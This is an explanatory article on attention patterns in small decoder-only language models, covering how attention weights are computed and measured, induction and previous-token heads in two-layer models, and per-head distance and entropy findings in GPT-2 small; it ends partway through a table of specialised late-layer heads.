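# Attention patterns across the layers of small decoder-only language models

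## What a causal attention matrix shows and how it is measured

A decoder-only language model, such as OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019), is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Its attention component carries information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. For each text, the model computes tables of weights, called attention patterns or attention matrices, that specify how much each position draws on each earlier one. Researchers plot these tables to form ideas about what different parts of the model do.

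A common generalisation about the plots is that a model's first layers attend to nearby words in clear, regular patterns, while its last layers spread their attention broadly over the text. Small models are well suited to checking this because a person can inspect each of their attention matrices. "Small" here means decoder-only models with a few million to about three billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and most of the models discussed below have fewer than 500 million.

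### How a model computes the weights

A model first splits its text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. In an example from *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023), the name "Dursley" becomes the three tokens "D", "urs" and "ley". Each token is then turned into a vector, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers in a small model. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer computes something from the current vector at each position and adds the result back. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues call this running sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). What one layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it. So when a late layer puts weight on position 7, the vector it uses from that position may already include information from positions 1 to 6.

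A layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part. The feed-forward part works on each position separately, so only attention moves information between positions. The attention part consists of several heads, which run in parallel and each add their output to the residual stream. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so it produces 144 attention matrices for every text. Layer and head numbers start from 0, and "head 5.1" means head 1 of layer 5.

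Inside a head, the computation for one token goes as follows.

1. The head multiplies the residual-stream vector at each position by three learned matrices. This gives a query, a key and a value for every token.
2. For token i, the head takes the dot product of its query with the key of each token j and divides by the square root of the vectors' length. The result is a score for the pair.
3. A causal mask sets the score to minus infinity wherever j comes after i, so that no token draws on the text that follows it.
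4. The softmax function turns the remaining scores into weights: it raises e to the power of each score and divides by the sum of the results.
5. The head adds up the values of tokens 1 to i, each multiplied by its weight, and passes the sum through one more learned matrix into the residual stream.

If the third token of a text has scores of 2, 0 and 1 for the first, second and third positions, the exponentials of those scores are 7.39, 1 and 2.72. Dividing each exponential by their sum, 11.11, gives weights of 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24, which are the third row of the attention matrix.

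Softmax makes every row sum to one, so a head cannot attend to nothing. In practice, a large share of attention goes to one position, usually the first token, regardless of the text's content. This position is called an attention sink.

The matrix shows which tokens a head moves information from, but not what information it moves. Elhage and colleagues point out that these are separate questions. The queries and keys determine the source tokens, while the value and output matrices determine what information is moved from them.

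### Five shapes on five tokens

If each word in "the cat saw the cat" is one token, a head's attention matrix for this text has five rows and five columns. Each row corresponds to the token that attends, and each column to a token that receives attention. The causal mask sets every weight above the diagonal to zero. When larger weights are plotted as brighter cells, the matrices of most heads resemble one of a few basic shapes or a blend of them.

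A bright diagonal means that every token attends to its own position. This is called diagonal attention here because "self-attention" names the whole mechanism. A bright line just below the diagonal indicates a previous-token head, in which each token attends to the one before it ("cat" to "the", "saw" to "cat"). A bright first column means that every token attends to the first one, which is the pattern of an attention sink.

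The positions of scattered bright points usually depend on the words in the text. An induction head produces such points by attending from a repeated token to the token that followed an earlier occurrence. In the example, the second "the" would attend to the first "cat", and the second "cat" to "saw". When a longer passage repeats, these points form a short diagonal streak away from the main diagonal.

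The fifth shape is even attention, in which each token spreads its weight equally over everything it can attend to. One might expect a uniformly grey plot. The causal mask prevents that, because token i has only i positions to share its weight among, and each of them receives 1/i:

| | the | cat | saw | the | cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **the** | 1 | | | | |
| **cat** | 1/2 | 1/2 | | | |
| **saw** | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | | |
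| **the** | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | |
| **cat** | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 |

The top left corner is bright and the bottom row is dim, although each token's attention is spread evenly over the positions available to it. The average weight on the diagonal is (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5) / 5, or 0.457. From that number alone, a reader could easily conclude that the head attends mostly to the current token. The first column holds the same five fractions, so the average weight on the first token is also 0.457, and a reader could also mistake the head for one that uses the first token as an attention sink.

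The effect is weaker in longer sequences, and over 100 tokens the average diagonal weight of even attention is 0.052. But the top left corner of the plot stays just as bright, and people tend to plot short example sentences.

Evenly spread attention also gives a baseline for two other quantities. The first is the entropy of a row, which measures how widely the row spreads its weight. For an even row at position i it is log i, which *Length Generalization of Causal Transformers without Position Encoding* (2024) notes is the highest value the mask allows. The second is the average distance between the attending token and the tokens it attends to. For an even row this is (i−1)/2, since the possible distances run from 0 to i−1 with equal weight. Averaged over all rows of an n-token text, the distance is (n−1)/4, or about 7 tokens in a text of 28 and about 250 in a text of 1,000. Because this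 baseline grows with the length of the text, an attention distance is hard to interpret without knowing that length.

### Why an untrained model starts near even attention

Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, models a newly initialised decoder with this matrix, called the Cesàro matrix. Before training, the weights that produce queries and keys are random numbers centred on zero. Any pair of tokens therefore has an average score of zero, and the softmax gives each of the i positions a weight of about 1/i. Rotary position embeddings, a common way of encoding word order by rotating queries and keys, do not change this, because a random vector that is equally likely to point in any direction remains so after a rotation.

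Scores that average zero do not make attention exactly even, because individual scores scatter around zero and the softmax amplifies the scatter. If the scores in a long row follow a normal distribution with a modest variance s², the entropy of the row is about s²/2 below log i. With a variance of 1 and a row of 1,000 tokens, the entropy is about 0.5 below its maximum of 6.9, so the row is still broad. According to *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them* (2025), once the variance passes a threshold, attention at initialisation concentrates on a few tokens picked by chance, and a model that starts this way trains badly. Attention therefore starts out nearly even only in models with suitably small initial weights. *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (2026) analyses a model in which every weight starts at zero. Its attention is exactly even and remains so after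 the first training step, because that step changes only the output weights.

Chowdhury tested his account on an untrained 24-layer model, Qwen2-0.5B, with texts of 2,048 tokens. He measured how strongly the vector at the last position responds to a small change at each input position, and found a rank correlation of 0.99 with the prediction from stacked even matrices. Untrained GPT-2 small and medium gave the same general shape. This supports even rows only indirectly, because he measured influence through the whole network rather than attention weights. In the five-token example, one layer of even attention gives the last token a share of 0.2 from each of the five tokens. After two such layers, ignoring the residual stream, the shares are 0.457, 0.257, 0.157, 0.090 and 0.040, because the first token also reaches the last through all the others. This strong tilt toward the start of the text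 doesn't appear in the last row of either matrix.

A trained model can therefore show broad attention that it did not learn. A head whose rows are nearly even may have learned to average over the text, or training may have hardly changed it, and its matrix looks the same in both cases.

### The measures

In what follows, Aᵢⱼ is the weight that token i gives to token j, n is the number of tokens, and logarithms are natural.

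Attention entropy is, for one row,

Hᵢ = −Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ log Aᵢⱼ

where j runs from 1 to i. It is 0 if all the weight sits on one token. *Stabilizing Transformer Training by Preventing Attention Entropy Collapse* (2023) takes the plain average over rows as the entropy of the whole matrix. Since the maximum grows with i, other work divides by it:

Hᵢ / log i

This normalised version, the default in *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026), runs from 0 to 1 and leaves out the first row, where both numbers are zero. (That study also averages the weights of a layer's heads before it takes the entropy, which can make a set of focused heads look diffuse.)

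Raw and normalised entropy can lead to different conclusions about the same head. For example, a head that always put half its weight on the current token and half on the one before would have a raw entropy of 0.69 in every row from the second on. Its normalised entropy would fall from 1 in the second row to 0.43 in the fifth and 0.10 in the thousandth, so the head would appear to grow steadily more focused even though its behaviour stayed the same.

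Attention distance is the average number of tokens between the attending token and its targets, with each distance counted in proportion to its weight. Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, computed it for GPT-2 small as

D = Σᵢ Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ (i − j) / Σᵢ Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ

over all the sentences of a corpus. With complete rows the denominator is just the number of rows. It matters in their case because they left out all attention to the first token, which they considered uninformative.

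That choice affects entropy a great deal. Suppose the hundredth token of a text puts 0.8 of its attention on the first token and spreads the remaining 0.2 evenly over the other 99. With the first token included, the entropy is 1.42, or 31% of the maximum, which is fairly focused. Dropping the first token and rescaling the rest to sum to one, as Vig and Belinkov did for entropy, makes the row perfectly even and raises its entropy to the maximum. They skipped tokens that gave the first position more than 90% of their attention, so that small remainders would not dominate the result, but this row falls below that threshold and would have been included.

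Three further measures are averages over particular cells of the matrix:

- First-token share: (1/n) Σᵢ Aᵢ₁, the mean of the first column. It is the first entry of what *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) calls marginal attention, the attention each position receives from a head, averaged over the attending positions.
- Diagonal share: (1/n) Σᵢ Aᵢᵢ, the mean of the diagonal. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) uses it to pick out heads that attend to the current token.
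- Previous-token share: the mean of Aᵢ,ᵢ₋₁ over tokens 2 to n, that is, of the cells just below the diagonal.

These measurements also depend on the choice of text. For the previous-token share, *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) used sequences of random tokens, while *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) used examples from ordinary training text. Random tokens remove grammar and meaning, so a high share on them suggests that the head responds to position. In ordinary text, the previous token is often also the most important one for grammar.

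Approximate rank measures how many independent patterns a matrix contains. A singular value decomposition breaks a matrix up into components, each of them a single row pattern repeated at different strengths, and gives each a size σ, from the largest, σ₁, to the smallest, σₙ. The approximate rank is the smallest k for which

(σ₁² + … + σₖ²) / (σ₁² + … + σₙ²) ≥ 0.90

*When Attention Collapses* (Sanyal, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2024) sets the threshold at 90%. A matrix whose rows are identical has rank 1.

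Here are all the measures for "the cat saw the cat". The first five heads are pure versions of the basic shapes. The repeated-text head attends to the first token when there is no repetition to match. The sixth head is more like one you might find in practice. It gives a weight of 0.8 to the previous token, 0.1 to the current one and 0.1 to the first.

| Where the weight goes | Diagonal share | Previous-token share | First-token share | Mean distance | Mean raw entropy | Approximate rank |
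|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current token | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 5 |
| Previous token | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 4 |
| First token | 0.20 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 1 |
| Repeated text | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 1.40 | 0.00 | 3 |
| Evenly over all | 0.46 | 0.32 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 2 |
| Mostly previous token | 0.28 | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.84 | 0.45 | 4 |

Entropy is zero for the first four heads, even though they do entirely different things. The sixth head gives the current token a weight of 0.1 at every position after the first, but its diagonal share is 0.28 because the first token can attend only to itself. The previous-token head and the even head have similar distances, 0.8 and 1.0, because the sequence has only five tokens. Over 100 tokens, the distances would be 0.99 and 24.75.

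Only the bright first column has a rank of exactly 1. Evenly spread attention is less degenerate than it sounds, because the causal mask gives its rows different lengths. Its largest component accounts for only 75% of the total, and it takes two components to pass 90%.

### The claim about early and late layers

*Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (January 2026), an overview, states the common generalisation that early layers tend to have lower entropy and later layers often have higher entropy. It also describes attention in early layers as local, with high weights near the diagonal, and attention in late layers as often diffuse, gathering information from many positions. It attributes the entropy claim to unnamed "empirical studies". For the patterns of individual heads, it cites a study of BERT, an encoder model with no causal mask, in which tokens also attend to later tokens. The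 claim therefore needs separate evidence for decoder-only models, and some evidence suggests the opposite. In the models without position encodings examined in *Length Generalization of Causal Transformers without Position Encoding*, the lower layers have high entropy, close to the maximum of log i.

The generalisation combines two independent claims, that early layers are local and structured and that late layers are diffuse. Attention distance and the diagonal and previous-token shares help test the first, provided they are compared with the values even attention would give on texts of the same length. Normalised entropy helps test the second, though the result may depend on whether the first token is included. In a model with a strong attention sink in its late layers, the first claim could be true and the second false.

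"Local", "structured" and "low entropy" are also three different properties, which the generalisation tends to conflate. A head that spreads its weight evenly over the last 20 tokens of a 1,000-token text is local, but its entropy is as high as it can be within that window. *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol* (2026) makes the same distinction for image models, so it reports distance and entropy separately. Vig and Belinkov found the reverse combination in GPT-2 small, where head 5.1, which attends to words in repeated phrases, has the longest average distance of all 144 heads and one of the lowest entropies.

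Structure is the hardest of the three to define, and no single formula measures it. Roughly, a head is structured if a short rule predicts where its weight will go. "Attend to the previous token" is such a rule, and so is "attend to whatever followed this word last time", which may reach back hundreds of tokens. By that standard, attention spread evenly over all available tokens is also perfectly structured, even though it has the highest possible entropy.

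## Two-layer models: heads that look at the current token, the previous token and repeated text

A model needs at least two layers for one attention head to use the output of another. The simplest model for matching attention patterns with functions therefore has two layers and no feed-forward blocks, so attention heads do all the computing between the token vectors and the prediction.

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, trained such a model with 3,355,016 parameters. It has eight heads in each layer, a residual stream of 256 numbers per token and a vocabulary of 5,000 tokens. They trained it for 50,000 steps on about five billion tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of text. *Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) continues the work on this model and lists five of its heads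 by type. Heads 0.1 and 0.4 attend to the previous token, head 0.5 attends to the current token, and heads 1.6 and 1.7 are induction heads. The other eleven heads have no such label.

The numbers apply to one training run. Wang and colleagues compared this model with three others that had the same architecture but different starting weights and training data order. The models' overall organisation was very similar, but different heads performed tasks such as induction.

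The model supplies each token's position to the queries and keys but not to the values. A head can therefore easily learn a rule such as "attend to the previous token", but it can't pass a token's position on to the next layer.

### Three patterns on one text

Elhage and colleagues studied their own two-layer model on the first paragraph of a Harry Potter novel, which repeats the name "Dursley". The shorter text "Mr. Dursley, Mrs. Dursley, Dudley Dursley" also repeats it. Suppose that a special start token comes first, "Dursley" is again three tokens, "Dudley" is split into "D", "ud" and "ley", and each title and punctuation mark is a separate token. The matrices below show where each head would attend over the first twelve tokens if it followed its rule perfectly. In each row, # marks the position that receives all the weight, and dots mark positions that receive none.

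```
        current token   previous token  repeated text
start   #               #               #
Mr      ·#              #·              #·
.       ··#             ·#·             #··
D       ···#            ··#·            #···
urs     ····#           ···#·           #····
ley     ·····#          ····#·          #·····
,       ······#         ·····#·         #······
Mrs     ·······#        ······#·        #·······
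.       ········#       ·······#·       ···#·····
D       ·········#      ········#·      ····#·····
urs     ··········#     ·········#·     ·····#·····
ley     ···········#    ··········#·    ······#·····
```

The left and middle matrices would look the same for any twelve tokens, but the right matrix, which shows an induction head, depends on the words. In its first eight rows, attention goes to the start token because no token has repeated yet. A diagonal streak begins at the second full stop.

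Attention patterns in real heads are less tidy. The previous-token head in Elhage and colleagues' model also gave some weight to the current token and the token two places back, so its plot has a blurred band instead of a thin line.

The plot of head 0.5 looks almost the same as those of heads 0.1 and 0.4, except that the bright line is shifted by one cell. But a previous-token head brings in information that the current position did not have, while a perfectly diagonal head moves nothing between positions. The diagonal head's output at "urs" is a transformed copy of what the residual stream already held there.

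In a model without feed-forward parts, a diagonal head, which attends mostly to the current token, is the only component of layer 0 that can change a token's own vector without mixing in other tokens. Some of these heads write back roughly the negative of what they read, which Elhage and colleagues suggest might delete information that later layers no longer need. The attention matrix doesn't show whether a head deletes or amplifies information, because that depends on the value and output matrices.

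### How the two layers complete a repeated name

For example, when the model reaches the "D" of "Mrs. Dursley", the previous-token head and the induction head work together to predict the next token.

1. At the first "urs", the previous-token head in layer 0 attends to the "D" before it. It adds a vector to the residual stream at "urs" that amounts to "the token before this one was D".
2. At the second "D", the induction head in layer 1 computes a query from the current token, "D".
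3. The induction head also computes a key for every earlier position from the residual stream, which by now includes the output of layer 0. The key at the first "urs" therefore carries the information about "D", and it matches the query. The key at the first "D" does not match, because the token before that one was a full stop.
4. The softmax gives most of the weight to the first "urs". The induction head copies the identity of that token, and its output raises the probability that "urs" comes next.

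At the next position, the same steps lead from "urs" to the first "ley". This produces the diagonal streak in the matrix.

The method would not work in a single layer, because the key at "urs" would then contain nothing about the token before it. Elhage and colleagues found induction heads only in models with at least two attention layers. They call the connection K-composition, since the output of one head enters the key of another, and they measure its strength as

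‖W_QK W_OV‖ / (‖W_QK‖ ‖W_OV‖)

where W_OV is the combined value and output matrix of the layer-0 head, W_QK is the combined query and key matrix of the layer-1 head, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score depends only on the weights, so it can reveal a connection that no particular text happens to activate. (A software bug distorted the original diagram of these scores, and the article now carries a correction.)

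The rule fails later in the example, at the "D" of "Dudley". Both earlier copies of "D" were followed by "urs", so the induction head raises the probability of "urs" when the correct token is "ud". At the last "D", two of the three earlier copies were followed by "urs" and one by "ud". If all three match equally well, the head puts two thirds of its weight on "urs" and one third on "ud", so it favors "urs", which is again correct.

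*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* tested how much of a real model's behaviour this account explains. It used another two-layer model with eight heads per layer, trained on web text, in which head 0.0 attends to the previous token and heads 1.5 and 1.6 are induction heads. The method feeds unrelated text into every route through the network that an explanation treats as unimportant, then measures how much the model's loss (its prediction error) changes on each token. A score of 100% means the loss never changes, and 0% means the explanation does no better than assuming the induction heads do nothing.

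The simple account assumes that the queries and values of the induction heads depend only on the token at their own position, received directly, and that the keys depend only on the previous-token head. This account scored 28.2%. But several heads in layer 0 put a lot of attention on the current position, and the induction heads could also read the token through them. Allowing for this raised the score for the queries alone from 48.7% to 72.6% and for the values from 64.1% to 86.2%. With a similar change to the keys, the whole account scored 48.6%. The score for the keys hardly improved, because they also used information from before the previous token.

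So diagonal attention in layer 0 carries information that the induction heads rely on, and results from the 3-million-parameter model are consistent with this. Wang and colleagues perturbed the weights of one head at a time and measured how the loss on particular tokens varied with the overall loss. When they sorted heads by these responses, heads 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5 stood out together in layer 0, as did the two induction heads in layer 1. The corresponding heads stood out in all four training runs, and the researchers count the current-token head as part of the induction mechanism. This evidence would be weak on its own, because heads can respond to the same tokens without exchanging information, but the path-patching result shows a plausible route for that exchange.

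### The same head on different texts

If the example had stopped at "Mrs", an induction head's matrix would have shown only a bright first column, exactly like that of a head that always attends to the first token. In a longer example with 25 different tokens after a start token, an ideal induction head puts all its weight on the start token in every row, so its first-token share is 1. If the same 25 tokens appear three times in a row, only 26 of the 76 rows do this, and the share falls to 0.34. Two stripes appear, 24 and 49 places below the main diagonal, because each token in the third copy has two earlier matches.

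Elhage and colleagues tested their explanation on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. The induction heads found the repeats even though the text had no grammar or meaning.

A heatmap of one ordinary sentence can easily miss the induction pattern, because short sentences repeat few words. The heatmap will probably show induction heads attending to the first token, for reasons a later section explains. Such a heatmap is not evidence that layer 1 does little.

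Elhage and colleagues partly avoid the problem by plotting value-weighted attention, which multiplies each weight by the length of the value vector at the attended position. The value vectors at resting positions are small, so the bright column fades and any real matches stand out. This helps identify an idle head, but it can't show what the head would do on a different text.

Tests with a planted pattern are more direct. To find previous-token heads, Hoogland and colleagues generated 10,000 sequences of 16 to 64 random tokens and measured the attention from the last token to the one before it. For induction heads, they generated 10,000 sequences of 128 random tokens in which one token occurred twice, and measured the attention from its second occurrence to its first. The usual test instead measures attention to the token after the first occurrence, where an induction head should attend.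 A head that attends to the first occurrence itself is a duplicate-token head, a type found in GPT-2 small.

It is also possible to measure how much a pattern depends on the text. For row i over N texts, attention variability is

Vᵢ = Σₛ Σⱼ |Aᵢⱼ(s) − Āᵢⱼ| / 2N

where Aᵢⱼ(s) is the weight in text s and Āᵢⱼ is its average over all the texts. A perfect previous-token head scores 0. If a head attended to a different position in each of ten texts, it would score 0.9, even though its entropy was zero every time.

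Hoogland and colleagues applied this measure to a separate model with 51,717 parameters, which they trained on number sequences for linear regression. In this model, the heads whose attention became concentrated during training also became less variable, and some settled into fixed patterns such as attending to the previous token. Induction heads in language models are an exception to this association, because their attention can be just as concentrated but its target changes with the text.

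### How the patterns form in training

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) made induction heads well known partly because of how they appear. They form within a short period early in training, during which the model abruptly gets better at using earlier text to predict later text. Hoogland and colleagues followed the 3-million-parameter model through this change and divided its training into stages:

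| Training steps | What the model learned to predict | What happened to attention |
|---|---|---|
| 0–900 | Common pairs of tokens | Position information made no difference yet |
| 900–6,500 | Common sequences of three or four tokens | Some layer-0 heads began to favour the previous token |
| 6,500–8,500 | No new ability identified | Heads 0.1 and 0.4 attended more to the previous token |
| 8,500–17,000 | Repeated text | Heads 0.1 and 0.4 continued to sharpen, and heads 1.6 and 1.7 became induction heads |
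| 17,000–50,000 | No significant change found | No significant change found |

The researchers used plateaus in the local learning coefficient, not attention patterns, to choose the stage boundaries. This coefficient estimates the model's complexity from how its loss responds to small changes in the weights. Five runs with different random seeds all went through the first four stages, but the researchers do not claim that other architectures or data would produce the same sequence.

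*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) applied a version of the same estimate to individual heads in this kind of model. The heads' curves were similar at the start of training and later diverged in a way distinctive to each type of head.

The induction pattern appeared quite late, but the connection behind it developed earlier. Wang and colleagues report that the K-composition scores between the heads that would become previous-token heads and those that would become induction heads rose gradually from around step 2,000, then more steeply from about step 8,500. Most of the change in the induction heads' attention came after that. For several thousand steps, the weights were changing in a way that attention plots would not have revealed. Some of the suddenness may come from the softmax. A match has to outscore many other positions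 before it receives much weight, so a steady rise in its score can produce an abrupt change in attention.

If training had stopped at step 8,500, layer 0 would already have had recognisable previous-token heads, but layer 1 would have had no working induction heads. Someone comparing the two layers could have concluded that early layers are structured and late layers diffuse, when the difference came from short training rather than depth. A low induction score does not show what layer 1's attention looked like at that point. It could have been spread broadly, as at initialisation, or concentrated on the first token or nearby tokens.

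### Partial matches and larger models

The examples so far involve only exact matches. D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026) studied partial matches in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*. They trained two-layer models on artificial sequences with a vocabulary of five tokens, in which the last two tokens determine the probabilities for the next one. These probabilities differ from sequence to sequence, so the model has to estimate them from the earlier tokens in each sequence.

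In the mechanism they describe, one head in layer 0 copies the previous token and another copies the token two places back. A head in layer 1 then compares the current pair of tokens with the pair before each earlier position. In the simplest version, its attention weight is proportional to

exp(β × number of matching tokens)

where β controls how strict the head is. Suppose β is 2 and the text consists of 64 tokens picked at random. On average, about 2.5 positions match on both tokens, 20 match on one and 40 on neither. Full matches then get only 42% of the attention, partial matches get 46% and the rest get 12%. With a β of 5, the full matches would get 95%.

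The broader version can predict better than exact matching, although it may look like a failed induction head. Exact matches are rare in a short text, and a prediction based on two or three examples is unreliable. Including partial matches is similar to how older statistical language models combined counts for long and short sequences of words (n-grams).

The trained models adapted their attention to the data. In one task, contexts that shared their most recent token tended to have similar continuations, which made partial matches informative. The layer-1 head attended to both full and partial matches, with more weight on those that shared the most recent token. A standard two-layer transformer with feed-forward parts learned the same pattern. In another task, the probabilities for different contexts were unrelated, so partial matches were uninformative. When a start token was available,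 the head attended to exact matches and that token.

Attention to the start token was useful in that second task because it mixed a fixed, even guess over all five tokens into the prediction, which guards against relying too heavily on a few examples. In the idealised version, the start token has the weight of five exact matches. If the text contains two such matches, the start token receives 5/7, or 71%, of the attention, and the head would seem mostly idle if judged by that share alone.

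These results come from tiny models and artificial data, but Anthropic also found inexact matching in a commercial language model, Claude Haiku 3.5. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) describe an interactive tool for examining attention heads, which they used to find induction heads throughout the model's layers. Those in early layers often copy literally, while some in later layers match words across languages, rhyming words, or items at corresponding positions in two lists. Claude Haiku 3.5 is not a small model, so these findings may not apply to small ones.

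One head that responds to rhyme attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". It copies what is there, as a literal induction head would, but it matches rhymes rather than identical tokens. A test for identical tokens would score this head too low. Later layers may therefore appear less structured partly because the usual tests detect only the simplest rule.

Luger and colleagues also found heads that behave differently on different kinds of text. Earlier work had studied one of these heads because it helps to compute the width of a line by attending from each line break to the previous one. On a broader range of text, the same head also attends from the last three digits of a year to the first, and from the end of a long word to its beginning, so a single sentence is unlikely to show all three behaviours.

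In another example, from a passage about a trip to Zambia, a head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a" with a weight of 0.87. An earlier head had copied information about Zambia to that position from the name of a Zambian charity, and the later head tends to attend from the name of one place to information about a different place. This is K-composition, as in the Dursley example. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight on the same "a" dropped to 0.08.

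## GPT-2 small: distance and spread of attention in all 144 heads

A two-layer model has few enough heads to study one at a time, but GPT-2 small has 144. In 2019, Vig and Belinkov computed the same summary measures for every head. Their results still apply because the released weights have not changed. Researchers still study the model. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) traces the connections between its heads, and *What Survives Distillation?* (2026) compares its attention entropy with that of DistilGPT-2, a smaller model trained to imitate it.

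Vig and Belinkov sampled 100,000 sentences from 10,000 English Wikipedia articles, which were not part of GPT-2's training data. They measured attention on 10,000 of the sentences and searched the full set for examples of what individual heads do. The average sentence had 27.7 tokens, so the results can't show how a head behaves over a page of text.

The measurements exclude the first token of each sentence, which received 57% of attention on average. That is about four times the 14% it would receive in a 28-token sentence if each token spread its attention evenly. The distances and entropies below therefore describe less than half of the model's attention. The end of this section covers how much this exclusion matters.

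### Distance and entropy by layer

Attention reaches furthest in the deepest layers, but distance does not grow steadily with depth. It is shortest in layers 2 to 4 and longer in layers 0 and 1. Vig and Belinkov suggest that this is because many heads in the first two layers have high entropy, and a head that spreads its attention over a whole sentence inevitably covers some long distances. (The next section looks at why the first layer's heads are so broad.)

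In this model, the idea that early layers are local fits layers 2 to 4 better than the layers before them. Distances also vary widely between heads, even within a layer, with a standard deviation of 3.6 tokens across heads. One head in layer 0 attends mainly to the current token, so its average distance is close to zero. Another spreads its attention roughly evenly over all the available tokens, so an average of the two would not represent either head. In a 28-token sentence, perfectly even attention has an average distance of 6.9 tokens once the first token is left out.

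Distance and entropy have a correlation of 0.61 across the 144 heads, so differences in entropy account for only about 37% of the variation in distance (0.61² ≈ 0.37). The link between the two also calls for caution in larger reasoning models. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* found that the difference in distance between tokens with focused and broad attention became much smaller when the analysis covered only the first 512 tokens of each response, which suggests that part of the difference came from the tokens' positions in the text.

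Head 5.1 is the clearest exception to the correlation. It has the longest average distance, 14.2 tokens, but an average entropy of only 0.41. Vig and Belinkov do not state the base of their logarithm, but 0.41 is low in either of the usual units, since attention split evenly between two tokens would have an entropy of 0.69 with natural logarithms and 1 with base 2.

A later experiment helps explain this combination. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) compared head 5.1 with 5.5, the other well-known induction head in layer 5, using the usual induction test on random tokens with repeats. When only the current token matched an earlier one, head 5.5 put about 0.7 of its attention on the token after the earlier match, while head 5.1 put less than 0.3 there. When two or more tokens in a row matched, head 5.1's attention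 to that token rose above 0.7 too.

They then tested the difference on ordinary text. In passages of the form "A B C … A B", where the next token should be C, they replaced the second A with a random token so that only B still matched. Head 5.1's average attention to C fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5's was still 0.43. Head 5.1 needs a longer match, which is rarer but identifies a particular position more reliably.

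When there is no such match, an induction head mostly attends to the first token, and Vig and Belinkov removed that attention. Their distance formula weights each token by the attention that remains. If a head has 0.9 left at a token with a match and 0.05 at a token without one, the token with the match counts 18 times as much. The 14.2 figure is therefore probably an average over repeated phrases, not head 5.1's distance at a typical token.

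### Heads that follow position and heads that follow content

Two heads with the same distance and entropy can still work very differently. One may always attend three tokens back, while the other attends to a certain kind of word that happens to be about three tokens back on average. To tell such heads apart, Vig and Belinkov introduced attention variability, which the previous section defined for a single row. For a whole head it is:

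Variability = Σₓ Σᵢ Σⱼ |Aᵢⱼ(x) − Āᵢⱼ| / (2 Σₓ Σᵢ Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ(x))

Here x runs over the sentences, and Āᵢⱼ is the weight averaged over them. Dividing by twice the attention left after removing the first token keeps the result between 0 and 1.

For example, suppose a head gives the first token 0.4 of its attention in each of two sentences, and gives the remaining 0.6 to the second token in one sentence and the third token in the other. The average weight on each of these last two tokens is 0.3, so the four deviations of 0.3 add up to 1.2. The remaining attention also totals 1.2, and dividing the sum of the deviations by twice that total gives a variability of 0.5, the highest possible value for two sentences. Including the first token would lower the variability to 0.3 and make the head seem more dependent on position, because that token's weight is the same in both sentences.

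Vig and Belinkov used only the first ten tokens of each sentence for this measure, so that every position had enough data. They report that position-based patterns looked the same at later positions. But the limit makes the measure less informative for heads such as 5.1, because ten tokens rarely contain a long repeated phrase.

Many heads in the first layers depend more on position than on content. They include the layer-0 head that attends to the current token and the one that spreads its attention evenly, so a head with low variability can have either very narrow or very broad attention.

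Head 4.11 had the lowest variability, at 0.004. It attends to the previous token almost regardless of the text, yet its attention matched grammatical structure best. Vig and Belinkov used a parser to find dependency relations, which link a word to the word it grammatically belongs to, such as a subject to its verb. They then calculated the share of each head's attention that connected two linked tokens, which was 42% for head 4.11.

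Head 4.11 does not necessarily analyse grammar. In the Wikipedia sentences, 42% of neighbouring tokens are in a dependency relation, so a head that always attended to the previous token would score 42% without responding to grammar. The chance of a relation drops to 7% at a distance of five tokens and 2% at ten. Vig and Belinkov found the highest grammatical agreement in layers 2 to 4, which also have the shortest attention distances, and across all heads agreement and distance have a correlation of −0.73. Differences in distance could therefore explain much of the variation in agreement between layers. A fairer test would compare each head with one that attends over the same distances but ignores the words.

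A head that follows a simple rule can still be important to the rest of the model. According to *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, head 4.11 ranks first among the heads that supply information to the keys of every induction head the study identified. It does the same job as the previous-token head in the Dursley example, and the induction heads' content-based patterns depend on it.

The same map sorts the heads into five groups by their connections, and each group spans at least eight of the twelve layers. Averaging by layer therefore mixes heads from different groups and separates heads that work together.

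### Specialised heads in the last two layers

To see what individual heads respond to, Vig and Belinkov ranked the 100,000 sentences by the single largest attention weight that a head produced in each. They describe three heads from the last two layers in detail:

| Head | Attends from | Attends to | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.10 | Part of an acronym | The word that supplies the next part | From "AM" in "AMSA" to "Safety" in "Australian Maritime Safety Authority" |
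| 11.2 | A comma | The place name before it | From the comma in "Marietta, Georgia" to the end of "Marietta" |
| 11.10 | The end of a noun phrase | Its main noun | From "Germany" to "prospects" in "prospects of Anglo-American assistance in another war with Germany" |

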